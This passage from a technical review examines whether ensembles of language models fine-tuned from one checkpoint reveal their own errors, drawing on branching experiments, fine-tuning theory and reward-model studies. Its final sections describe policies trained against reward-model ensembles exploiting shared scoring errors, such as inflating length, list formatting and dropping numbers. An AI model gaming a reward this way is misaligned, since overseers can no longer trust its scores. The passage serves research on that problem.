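The model with 2.7 million parameters has a loss of 1.542 bits per byte. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that 0.593 of this is unavoidable, so 0.949 is reducible. The spread of an independent pair is 0.030, or 3.2% of the reducible loss. The spread of a pair that branched at 125 bytes per parameter is 0.007, or 0.8%, and for a LoRA pair the share is about 0.3%. A very large ensemble would have about twice the spread of a pair. In models this small, disagreement therefore reflects only a small part of the error even when members are trained independently, and sharing pretraining removes most of that part.

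### LoRA in classification

*LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares two 16-member ensembles, both made by fine-tuning a vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, to classify photographs of skin lesions. One ensemble used LoRA, while the other, called the Explicit Ensemble, adjusted all the weights of every member. The LoRA members gave different labels more often than the fully fine-tuned members, and their weights also differed more. The strongest new directions that LoRA added to the weight matrices were nearly perpendicular between members, while the fully fine-tuned members stayed close to the pretrained weights.

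Both ensembles were fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, so the result doesn't show how either would compare with separately pretrained members. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point to this difference in baselines, but it doesn't fully explain the conflict, because they too compared LoRA with full-weight training from one checkpoint and found less spread with LoRA.

The choice of measure may explain more. Mühlematter and colleagues counted how often two members chose different labels and compared the members' overall distributions of predictions. Their reported losses also give a rough estimate of the spread if we treat a single model's loss as the members' average.

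| Dataset | Training | Loss of one model | Loss of the ensemble | Approximate spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | All weights | 1.138 | 0.536 | 0.602 |
| Skin lesions | LoRA | 0.569 | 0.342 | 0.227 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday images) | All weights | 1.181 | 0.745 | 0.436 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday images) | LoRA | 0.671 | 0.587 | 0.084 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | All weights | 0.345 | 0.234 | 0.111 |
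| SST-2 (film reviews) | LoRA | 0.292 | 0.208 | 0.084 |

By this measure, LoRA has the smaller spread on all three datasets, in line with the language-model result. But a larger spread is not always better. The fully fine-tuned models were overconfident, and averaging overconfident predictions greatly lowers the loss even when it changes few answers. On the skin lesions, ensembling raised accuracy from 84.1% to 85.8% with full fine-tuning and from 83.2% to 88.0% with LoRA, whose members seem to have made more varied mistakes with less confidence. On the film reviews, the only language task, the fully fine-tuned ensemble was slightly more accurate, at 93.2% against 92.7% for LoRA.

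### Disagreement in larger models

The branching models are far smaller than the language models in common use. To see how spread changes with size, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured it in publicly released models, on web text collected in August 2026. Three families, Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, include models pretrained several times with different seeds, the largest of which has 9.7 billion parameters. For the Qwen family, the researchers paired models of similar size from two generations.

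In each family, spread falls approximately as a power of the number of parameters N:

$$\text{spread} \propto N^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.08 \text{ to } 0.20$$

Increasing model size tenfold reduces the spread by 17% to 37%. The decline is slow partly because members keep disagreeing about hard-to-predict tokens, while their disagreement about easy tokens fades faster. The amount of training data has little effect. In the byte-level models, the spread between independent runs barely changed after the first 25 bytes of training data per parameter.

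The reducible loss of the pooled prediction, the invisible part, falls faster. Its exponents lie between 0.17 and 0.33, so it shrinks by 32% to 53% with each tenfold increase in size. If both trends hold, larger models disagree less in absolute terms, but disagreement between independent members reveals a larger share of the remaining error.

This share depends on the unavoidable loss E, which nobody can measure directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' best estimate is 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The upper limit is the lowest loss that any model in their tests achieved on this text, since the unavoidable loss cannot exceed it. Their measurements for Delphi, corrected to approximate a very large ensemble, give these shares:

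| Assumed unavoidable loss E (nats per byte) | Visible share, 447 million parameters | Visible share, 9.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The share rises with model size for every value of E in the estimated range, though only slightly at the lower end. It falls if E is zero, but then a perfect model could predict every next token with certainty. The larger Delphi models also trained on more text, so size is not the only difference between the models compared.

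Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also checked the result without E by using a stronger model's predictions as a stand-in for the truth. The estimated share again rose overall with size in the byte-level models and all four public families, although its level depended on which stronger model they used. Extrapolating to a trillion parameters gives shares between 13% and 33%, depending on the family. Even at the highest estimate, an ensemble of independently trained models would not reveal two-thirds of the reducible loss.

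### Does a large network average away its own disagreement?

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) proposes an explanation for the decline in disagreement. Suppose someone trains many models, sorts them into groups, averages the predictions within each group and measures disagreement only between the group averages. Averaging 64 independent models divides the variance by 64, so the group averages lie close together even if the individual models differ widely. As the groups grow, disagreement between them approaches zero. The models within each group still differ, but the measurement excludes those differences.

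Kirsch grouped 24 image classifiers and found that larger groups disagreed less about unfamiliar images. Their disagreement also became slightly worse at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones. A wide network may itself act like an ensemble, because each layer adds up the outputs of many units. If so, an ensemble of wide networks would behave like an ensemble of ensembles. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement did fall as Kirsch increased the width, while accuracy stayed about the same.

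Kirsch acknowledges that other explanations could fit these results. The digit experiment also weakens the practical concern, because the wider networks disagreed less but their disagreement was slightly better at distinguishing digits from pictures of clothing. Detection requires disagreement to be higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, and this can still hold when the overall level drops.

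In language models, spread declines slowly with size, which limits how much internal averaging there could be. If a network worked like an average over independent internal members, its spread would fall in proportion to their number. The measured exponents would then mean that a tenfold larger model has only 1.2 to 1.6 times as many such members. Real learning probably accounts for part of the decline, since larger language models are also more accurate, unlike Kirsch's wider digit classifiers. If internal averaging were the main cause, the visible share of the error should shrink with size, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that it grows.

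### Pretraining diversity in image models

An earlier paper, *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues, 2020), measured what diversity from pretraining adds after fine-tuning. It used 19 image-classification tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each. Some ensembles started from a single pretrained ResNet-50 and varied the fine-tuning. Others started from several pretrained networks, including "generalists", trained on the full pretraining dataset from different random initial weights, and "experts", trained on different parts of it.

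| Source of the differences between members | Average accuracy over 19 tasks |
|---|---|
| Random seeds in fine-tuning | 74.9% |
| Settings in fine-tuning, such as the learning rate | 75.6% |
| Separately pretrained generalists | 76.5% |
| Generalists and experts | 76.8% |

Diversity from pretraining beat the best diversity from fine-tuning by 1.2 points (76.8% against 75.6%), but the experts had seen different data, so seeds alone don't explain the gap. The generalists are closer to a pretrain ensemble. They beat the ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seeds by 1.6 points and the one that varied the fine-tuning settings by 0.9 points. The first comparison slightly favours the generalists, because Mustafa and colleagues fine-tuned each of them with four learning-rate schedules and could choose among the results.

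These gains look small compared with the losses of spread in the branching experiment, but two members can choose the same answer while assigning it very different probabilities. The advantage of pretraining diversity was larger on unusual inputs. In a separate test on altered versions of ImageNet, ensembles of experts pretrained on different data were on average 2.2 points more accurate than ensembles that varied the fine-tuning settings.

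### From branching to fine-tuning

The branching experiment measures the effect of a shared history more directly than the image results do, but it doesn't test fine-tuning, because the branches continue training on the same kind of text instead of learning a new task. Its largest model also has only 170 million parameters.

This difference could make fine-tuned members disagree either more or less than the branches did. The branches split while the learning rate was still at its peak, so they could move far apart. Developers usually fine-tune a finished checkpoint in smaller steps, which would keep the members closer together. But fine-tuning can also increase disagreement, because a new task often brings a new final layer with random weights, as in Gleave and Irving's reward models, and a small dataset can leave many rules equally plausible. The 100 BERT models in Juneja and colleagues'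 study shared all their pretraining and still disagreed widely about the trick questions.

Fine-tuning also changes the control group of separately pretrained models. These models may become more alike when they all learn from the same few thousand examples, in which case sharing a checkpoint would remove less disagreement than the branching law suggests. It would remove more if their different pretraining leads them to different shortcuts.

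## Why do members make the same confident mistakes?

The linear approximation that explains why model soups work also explains shared mistakes. As long as fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, member i's output is

$$f_i(x) \approx f_0(x) + g(x)\cdot d_i$$

Here $f_0(x)$ is the pretrained model's output on input x, and $d_i$ is the change in member i's weights. The gradient $g(x)$ gives the sensitivity of the output to each weight. Every member has the same $f_0(x)$ and $g(x)$. Splitting each weight change into the members' average change and an individual remainder, $d_i = \bar{d} + e_i$, gives

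$$f_i(x) \approx f_0(x) + g(x)\cdot\bar{d} + g(x)\cdot e_i$$

All members share any error in $f_0(x)$, which comes from pretraining, or in $g(x)\cdot\bar{d}$, which comes from what they all learned during fine-tuning. Their predictions can differ only through $g(x)\cdot e_i$.

### Which answers does fine-tuning change?

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, work out how training on one example affects the answer to another. One step of gradient descent on a training example $x_t$ changes the output on x by about

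$$-\eta\,\chi_t\; g(x)\cdot g(x_t)$$

where η is the learning rate and $\chi_t$ measures how strongly the loss on $x_t$ pushes the output. If the gradients of the two inputs barely overlap, the product $g(x)\cdot g(x_t)$ is close to zero and the answer to x stays the same. If that holds for every fine-tuning example, all members return $f_0(x)$, whether it is right or wrong.

Suppose a pretrained model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It can answer only Sydney or Canberra, and its log-odds for Sydney (the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) are 3, so it gives Sydney a probability of 95.3%. A developer fine-tunes five copies to form an ensemble, using customer-service conversations that never mention Australia. The fine-tuning changes the members' log-odds by only −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

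All five members then answer "Sydney", with probabilities between 94.3% and 96.1%. Their disagreement, measured by BALD, is about 0.0005 nats, less than 0.02% of their average loss of 3.05 nats. If one of the five instead gave Canberra 95.3%, BALD would be about 0.35 nats. A member would need a shift 15 times as large as the largest one here to change its answer.

For small shifts on a question with two possible answers, there is a simple approximation:

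$$\text{BALD} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,s^2$$

Here p is the average probability that the members give to one answer, and s is the standard deviation of their log-odds. Confident errors get low disagreement scores because p(1 − p) is small when the model is confident and s is small when fine-tuning barely affects the answer. If the pretrained model had been undecided between the two cities, the same shifts would have produced over five times as much disagreement. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct, so a true belief held with the same confidence gets the same score. In this regime, disagreement mostly reflects the pretrained model's existing uncertainty.

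### Where the approximation fails

Malladi and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning RoBERTa-base behaves like training a linearised model, using 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. They counted a task as fitting this description if the linearised model achieved at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning and the gradients changed little during training. Eight tasks met both conditions consistently. Half is a lenient threshold, since much of the improvement could still be nonlinear.

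They also tried to solve each task using only the pretrained model's gradients. With 16 examples per class, this gave 88.3% accuracy on film reviews, against 89.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. When the task was sorting questions by type, accuracy was only 56.0%, against 80.3%. The film-review task had a natural fill-in-the-blank prompt, so the model could reuse its pretrained output layer. The prompt for question types was just a colon, which gave the model little indication of the task.

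A new output layer also weakens the approximation. On some tasks, the gap between the gradient method and fine-tuning was 3 points with a prompt but up to 16 points with a new classification layer. If the new layer starts with different random weights in each member, the starting outputs $f_0(x)$ also differ. But the layers below it still start identical, so the members begin with the same internal features.

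Large updates are another exception to the linear approximation. On news topics, the pretrained gradients were enough to solve the task, but the best fine-tuning runs used a higher learning rate and did not behave linearly. If the approximation held exactly, members trained to convergence from the same weights on the same examples would make nearly the same predictions, whatever the order of the examples. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found sizable differences in performance between BERT runs that varied only in their random seeds, especially on small datasets, so the approximation probably underestimates disagreement in such cases.

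Malladi and colleagues prove that if full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent behaves linearly, LoRA with a high enough rank changes the outputs in almost the same way. The different random matrices that LoRA members start from would then have little effect on their outputs. This does not explain why the spread rose with rank in Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' larger models, but those members trained on billions of bytes, and the linear approximation is unlikely to hold over that much training.

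### Five sources of shared error

An error that all members share can have several causes, each with its own remedy. Members pretrained with different seeds would disagree on some of these errors, which would reveal them even if no member gave the right answer. The middle column of the table is based on reasoning about how each error arises, not on an experiment that separated the five causes.

| Source of the error | Would other pretraining seeds reveal it? | What could remove it? |
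|---|---|---|
| A fact absent from the pretraining text | Sometimes, if the members guess differently | Text that contains the fact |
| A false fact learned from that text | Rarely, if the text repeats it consistently | Different or corrected text |
| A feature that the network never came to represent | Yes, if chance decided what the network learned | Another seed, or else different data or a different architecture |
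| Too little capacity | Mostly not | A larger model or a different architecture |
| Errors in the common fine-tuning data | No | Different fine-tuning data |

Members of a finetune ensemble inherit the pretrained model's guess about the birthplace of someone who does not appear in the pretraining text. Separately pretrained members might give five different cities, but this isn't guaranteed. They might all give Paris because the person has a French name.

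The linear approximation shows why fine-tuning can't easily add a feature that the pretrained network lacks. If the network's output has nearly the same gradient with respect to the weights at two inputs, any small weight change moves both outputs by nearly the same amount. No member can learn to treat the two inputs differently, whatever the order of its training data. A different pretraining run may learn the feature, unless the data or the architecture prevent it.

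Ravanbakhsh and colleagues define capacity error as the gap between the true probabilities and the best prediction that any model in a given family can make. Comparing members of the family doesn't reveal this gap, though averaging them can reduce it slightly, because the average may lie outside the family. The size of the gap remains uncertain. Loss falls along a regular curve as model size increases, but they could not tell from their data whether the curve describes all of the reducible loss or only the part that the members share.

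Errors in the fine-tuning data affect the ensemble through the average change $\bar{d}$. If each member trains on its own random half of the data, a single mislabelled example reaches only about half the members, but a mistake that labellers make consistently reaches all of them. This is a particular risk for reward models trained on one set of human preferences.

### How much does fine-tuning change what a model knows?

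Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted factual questions by how well a pretrained model, PaLM 2-S, could already answer them. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, recording its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers each time. They then fine-tuned five copies of the model, four on questions from a single category each and one on a natural mixture. The table gives the range of test accuracy across the five copies when training stopped at its best point.

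| What the pretrained model could do | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Top answer always correct | 95.0–98.7% |
| Top answer sometimes correct | 52.9–69.9% |
| Correct only in some random samples | 6.5–14.1% |
| Never correct | 0.4–1.8% |

The choice of fine-tuning data mattered most on questions that the pretrained model answered inconsistently, as the linear approximation predicts. On questions that it never answered correctly, the five fine-tuned copies' accuracies add up to 4.4%, so all five were wrong on at least 95.6% of them. Gekhman and colleagues do not report whether the copies gave the same wrong answers or how confident they were.

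None of these test questions appeared in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts directly, but the model learns them slowly and becomes less accurate on other facts. When a copy was trained only on unfamiliar facts until it had memorised them, its accuracy on the best-known facts fell to 55.8%. Training on new facts also made answers about unrelated kinds of fact worse.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in newer models. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not. The model learned 94.6% of the new facts, but its accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. When the training set contained only known facts, that accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%.

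The model forgot more when new facts resembled old ones. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced the invented names with random identifiers, the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts. They attribute the forgetting to overlap between the model's representations of new and stored facts. Since members of an ensemble fine-tuned from one model start with the same representations, training on the same new facts could damage the same old ones in all of them, though the experiment didn't compare ensemble members.

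*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tested models on biomedical terms and their identifiers. The models learned facts faster if they already had some trace of them from pretraining, but rarely picked up facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

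*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared where models store facts before and after post-training. The researchers gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one of its internal states with the corresponding state from a true statement. If this made the model more likely to answer "true", that location helped to store the fact. In Llama-3.1-8B, the maps of important locations before and after post-training had correlations between 0.979 and 0.998. Internal states from the pretrained model almost always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed, so post-training had also developed new representations.

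Two models can store different facts in the same places, so these correlations don't prove that they make the same errors. The maps are also coarse, because they average over many statements and set the lower half of the range of values to zero. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises this work as showing that fine-tuning adjusts a model's confidence, not where it stores facts.

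Later stages of post-training can still make a model more reliable. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compared successive checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct. Preference training increased the numbers of supported claims and refusals, and reinforcement learning then raised the share of claims that were supported. A model can improve this way by making better use of what it already knows and declining more questions, without learning the missing facts.

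### How often do siblings make the same mistake?

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) provide the closest direct measurement in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds per task and recorded how often two members agreed and how often both were right. On tasks with two possible answers, subtracting the second figure from the first gives how often both members made the same mistake, and their error correlation can then be roughly estimated.

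| Task | Error rate | Both members wrong | Both wrong if errors were independent | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 15.0% | 12.3% | 2.2% | 0.79 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 5.5% | 3.9% | 0.3% | 0.69 |
| WiC (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?) | 31.6% | 21.1% | 10.0% | 0.52 |
| COPA (choosing a cause or effect) | 26.8% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 0.17 |

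When one BoolQ member is wrong, another is wrong on the same question 83% of the time. Five such members count as about 1.2 independent ones. The low correlation on COPA may come from runs that failed to learn the task, since accuracy there had a standard deviation of 12.8 points between seeds. On WiC, where the standard deviation was only 2.8 points, the members do seem to have made more varied mistakes.

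These figures are based on answers rather than probabilities, so they don't show how many of the shared errors were confident. Zhou and colleagues also had no separately pretrained members for comparison. No one seems to have directly measured shared confident errors on factual questions in larger generative models fine-tuned from one checkpoint.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) provides indirect evidence from 32 cognitive biases, such as choosing differently when the same option is worded as a gain or a loss. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each other's instruction data as well as their own, with three seeds for each combination. The models' bias scores grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by instruction data. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separated groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by pretrained model scored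 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014.

Even the highest of these scores indicates loose groups, and some biases varied substantially between seeds. The two pretrained models also differ in architecture and data, so the result doesn't show the effect of changing only the pretraining seed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise associates a shared developer and architecture with more agreement on wrong answers.

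### Patterns that resemble missing knowledge

Models that lack the same piece of knowledge should fail together on all the questions that need it. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) shows that other causes can produce the same pattern. Ali looked for groups of questions that models got right or wrong together more often than chance and differences in overall skill would explain.

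He began with repeated answers from a single model, whose knowledge does not change between repetitions. The test found no such groups in the 12 runs where each answer had its own random seed. It found them in all three runs where the questions in one repetition shared a seed or a set of worked examples. A shared seed supplies the same random numbers to every question, so a draw that favours the letter B does so on every question.

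The same problem could exaggerate agreement within an ensemble. Suppose two members both assign 70% probability to one answer and 30% to another. Their sampled answers match 58% of the time with independent random numbers but always match with the same random numbers, even though neither member is any more certain.

Ali then gave 500 multiple-choice questions to 24 models, reordering the options so that each correct answer appeared at every letter. After overall skill, the strongest pattern in the results followed the letter of the correct answer rather than the content of the question. This pattern depended largely on Llama-3.2-1B, which chose A in 81% of its replies when the options were in their original order. Its correct answers therefore clustered on questions whose answer was A, which made it look as if it knew the material in those questions.

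Members fine-tuned from one checkpoint may well inherit the same preference for certain answer letters. The shared errors this causes on a multiple-choice test would be weak evidence of gaps in knowledge, and they might disappear when the members answer in free text. Rotating the options can separate errors caused by letter preference from those caused by missing knowledge.

When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four positions, only a marginal pattern remained. The test could easily have missed more, because in simulations it detected a second skill half as strong as overall skill only about a fifth of the time. The remaining pattern depended mainly on two pairs of closely related models, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. After accounting for skill, the correlations within these pairs were 0.40 and 0.27, the two highest of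 all 276 pairs. Two successive Qwen models of the same size correlated at only 0.03. Ali did not test why the Phi and Llama pairs fail together, and overlapping training data could explain it even without a shared checkpoint.

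## Does the disagreement that remains predict errors?

Even a small amount of disagreement can help identify mistakes if members disagree more on the questions they get wrong. The most direct evidence for ensembles fine-tuned from one language model comes from reward models, where disagreement predicted errors only weakly. Reward models pretrained separately disagreed more and selected better responses, but they still shared some large errors. Tests on question answering mostly show that ensembles improve accuracy and calibration, which does not establish that disagreement predicts errors.

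### Choosing examples by disagreement

Gleave and Irving trained reward models with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post a person would prefer. They first tested active learning. If ensemble members disagree most on the comparisons they would learn most from, labelling those comparisons should improve the models fastest.

The 417-million-parameter ensemble could request labels for 4,096 of 92,858 comparisons. For each request, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and chose one. One rule chose the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most. Another, called Thompson sampling, picked a member at random and chose the example to which that member gave the highest reward. A third rule ignored disagreement and chose the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to 50%. None of the three rules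 did significantly better than choosing at random.

The third rule may fail because a prediction near 50% can reflect real differences in taste, which more labels would not resolve. On test comparisons of Reddit summaries, even the reward models trained on all the data agreed with the human labels 61% to 65% of the time, so chance plays a large part in this task. Disagreement between members should not reflect this chance, so the failure of the other two rules needs a different explanation. The disagreement scores might be poor, the rules might be a poor way to use them, or all comparisons might be about equally informative. Gleave and Irving doubt that the rule fully explains the failure, because Christiano and colleagues used a similar one successfully on about three-quarters of their simulated robotics tasks and Atari games.

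### Measuring disagreement against known errors

To test the disagreement scores directly, Gleave and Irving needed to know the correct probability for every comparison. They trained one reward model on all the human labels and used it as an oracle, treating its predictions as the true probabilities. They then trained an ensemble on a subset of the comparisons, with labels sampled from the oracle's probabilities. For each comparison, they measured error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's, which is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They measured disagreement as the variance of the members' probabilities.

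The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 1 would mean that sorting the comparisons by disagreement also sorted them by error, and 0 would mean the two orders were unrelated. At 0.36, disagreement accounts for about 13% of the variance in the error ranking. Larger models did modestly better. Training each member on its own random half of the data seemed to help slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

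These correlations look low, but even an ideal ensemble would not reach 1. Suppose that on each comparison the right answer lies about as far from the average prediction as a typical member does. If s is the standard deviation of the members' predictions and z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, the squared error is s²z², apart from a constant factor. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln(\text{squared error}) = \ln s^2 + \ln z^2$$

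Disagreement reveals the first term, but the second is luck. Its variance is π²/2, or about 4.9, so it can easily outweigh the differences in s² between comparisons. With only three members, the ensemble also estimates s² badly, which lowers the correlation further. Assuming that ln s² follows a normal distribution, this model gives the following approximate correlations:

| | 3 members | 42 members |
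|---|---|---|
| Ideal ensemble, standard deviation of ln s² = 1 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Ideal ensemble, standard deviation of ln s² = 2 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Measured by Gleave and Irving | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The measured values are not far below the best possible ones if the real uncertainty varies little between comparisons, but if it varies a lot, the ensemble misses much of what it should detect. Gleave and Irving do not report how much the uncertainty varies, so the correlation alone is not enough to tell how poor the disagreement scores are.

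The same model casts doubt on their suggestion that ensembles with thousands of members might be good enough. Extra members make the estimate of s² more precise, but 42 members already estimate it well. In the model, adding more raises the ideal correlation by only about 0.01.

The oracle test also doesn't compare disagreement with a simple baseline, the confidence of a single model. For small differences in log-odds, both the disagreement score and the error shrink when the predicted probability p is close to 0 or 1, because both contain the factor p(1 − p). The two could therefore be correlated even if the members' log-odds varied by the same amount on every comparison. In that case, one model's confidence might predict the errors just as well.

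Gleave and Irving could not test whether the shared checkpoint was the cause, because they had no separately pretrained ensemble to compare. The narrow task or the noisy labels could also have contributed.

### A comparison with separately pretrained judges

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, made the missing comparison of pretraining seeds. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The seed determined each copy's initial weights and the portion of the pretraining text it was trained on. They then fine-tuned each copy with five seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

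The tasks were judging Reddit summaries, judging an assistant's replies in a dialogue, and checking whether a news summary agrees with its article. On ordinary validation data, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy. For Reddit summaries, average accuracy rose from 65.8% for the smallest models to 71.4% for the largest, with standard deviations below one point.

Differences appeared when the reward models were used to select text. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Responses that the reward model overrates are more likely to be selected, so the selected response's score tends to be too high. A second reward model can reveal this error only if it does not overrate the same responses.

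Eisenstein and colleagues therefore had other reward models score each winner. Only some of these judges shared the chooser's pretraining. The table shows the average scores when the winner was chosen from 64 candidate summaries or 32 candidate replies.

| Task and model size | Chooser's score | Judges with the same pretraining | Judges with different pretraining | Share of the drop found with the same pretraining |
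|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 | 27% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 | 29% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 47% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 2.27 | 2.14 | 1.91 | 36% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 2.29 | 2.13 | 1.96 | 48% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 59% |

The last column is the drop in score under judges with the same pretraining, divided by the drop under judges with different pretraining. For the smallest summary models, the drops are 0.08 and 0.28, so judges that shared the chooser's pretraining detected only 27% as much overrating as the others. Even the larger drop may understate the overrating, because judges with different pretraining can share the chooser's errors too.

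The same data give a rough estimate of how much disagreement remains in a finetune ensemble. When choosing between two summaries, reward models with different pretraining picked different ones 19% to 22% of the time, compared with 10% to 14% for models with the same pretraining. If the differences between scores are roughly normally distributed, the variance between models with shared pretraining was about 26% to 42% of the variance between models with different pretraining. In dialogue, it was about 36% to 56%.

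The summary figures are close to the 25% to 38% of spread that remained after the latest branching point in Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' experiment. In both studies, the share also rose with model size. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the models, tasks and measures differ. But it suggests that fine-tuning on preferences does not make members nearly identical, even when they share all their pretraining.

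### Does more disagreement improve the choices?

Eisenstein and colleagues next grouped the reward models into ensembles of five and averaged their scores to choose a response. A much larger, separately pretrained T5 reward model compared each chosen response with one from the original language model. The table shows how often the chosen response won, again with 64 summaries or 32 replies to choose from.

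| Task and model size | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

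The finetune ensemble achieved about 40% of the pretrain ensemble's gain on summaries and 52% to 70% of it in dialogue. The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it could share some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on these preferences, to judge the responses chosen with the largest reward models. PaLM 2 also favored the responses chosen with either ensemble over those chosen with a single reward model. The pretrain ensemble had a significant advantage over the finetune ensemble on summaries but not in dialogue.

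These results show that averaging works better when members are more diverse, but not that disagreement identifies bad responses. An average can improve without anyone measuring how much the members disagree. For example, if one of five members wrongly adds 5 points to a response, the average rises by only 1 point, and a better response can still score higher.

A variant of the experiment tests disagreement more directly. It subtracted the standard deviation of the members' scores from their average, so a response the members disagreed on needed a higher average to win. If disagreement were a sign of overrating that averaging doesn't already correct, this penalty should have raised the win rate. In dialogue, it lowered the win rate for every ensemble, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. On summaries, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 1.0, and the gains were among the smaller models.

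The penalty used a fixed weight of one standard deviation, and a smaller weight might have worked better. Disagreement may also be high on unusually good responses, in which case the penalty removes some of the best candidates. Eisenstein and colleagues did not measure the correlation between disagreement and error for individual responses. They confirmed the first half of Gleave and Irving's explanation, that shared pretraining makes reward models too similar. It remains untested whether this similarity is also why disagreement predicted errors so weakly.

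### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Reinforcement learning optimizes more strongly against a reward model than best-of-n selection does. The language model repeatedly generates responses, and training updates its weights to raise their scores, so it can learn to exploit any error in the scoring. A penalty usually limits how far it can move from the original model.

The table shows the scores that the large evaluator gave the trained language model in dialogue when Eisenstein and colleagues weakened this penalty while using the smallest reward models.

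| Weight of the penalty | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the kind of reward model hardly mattered. With the weakest penalty, the finetune ensemble lost almost all of the apparent quality, while the pretrain ensemble lost less than a third of its best score. Larger reward models did better under the same weak penalty, and with 3 billion parameters the scores were 2.32, 2.48 and 2.55. Across summaries and dialogue, the pretrain ensembles gave a better balance between high scores and staying close to the original model. On the task that rewarded factual consistency, the two kinds of ensemble did about equally well.

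Reward models did disagree more as training moved the responses away from the original preference data, especially when they had different pretraining. A rise in disagreement could therefore warn a developer that the language model is entering unfamiliar territory. But some changes in the responses appealed to all the members:

- In dialogue, the share of replies formatted as lists rose to about 50%, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members used alone. In the preference data, only about 8% of replies had this format, whether people had preferred or rejected them.
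- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but none close to this length.
- Training for factual consistency made news summaries shorter and removed numbers. A summary that claims less has fewer chances to contradict the article.

These results come from pretrain ensembles, so different pretraining seeds did not prevent the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far from the data. A small preference for length can lead every member to score longer responses higher, and they may all continue this trend at lengths not seen in training.

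Their conclusion is more pessimistic than that of Coste and colleagues, who had argued that reward-model ensembles effectively prevent this kind of exploitation. Coste and colleagues used artificially generated preference labels and did not test separately pretrained members.

### Ten scores from one network

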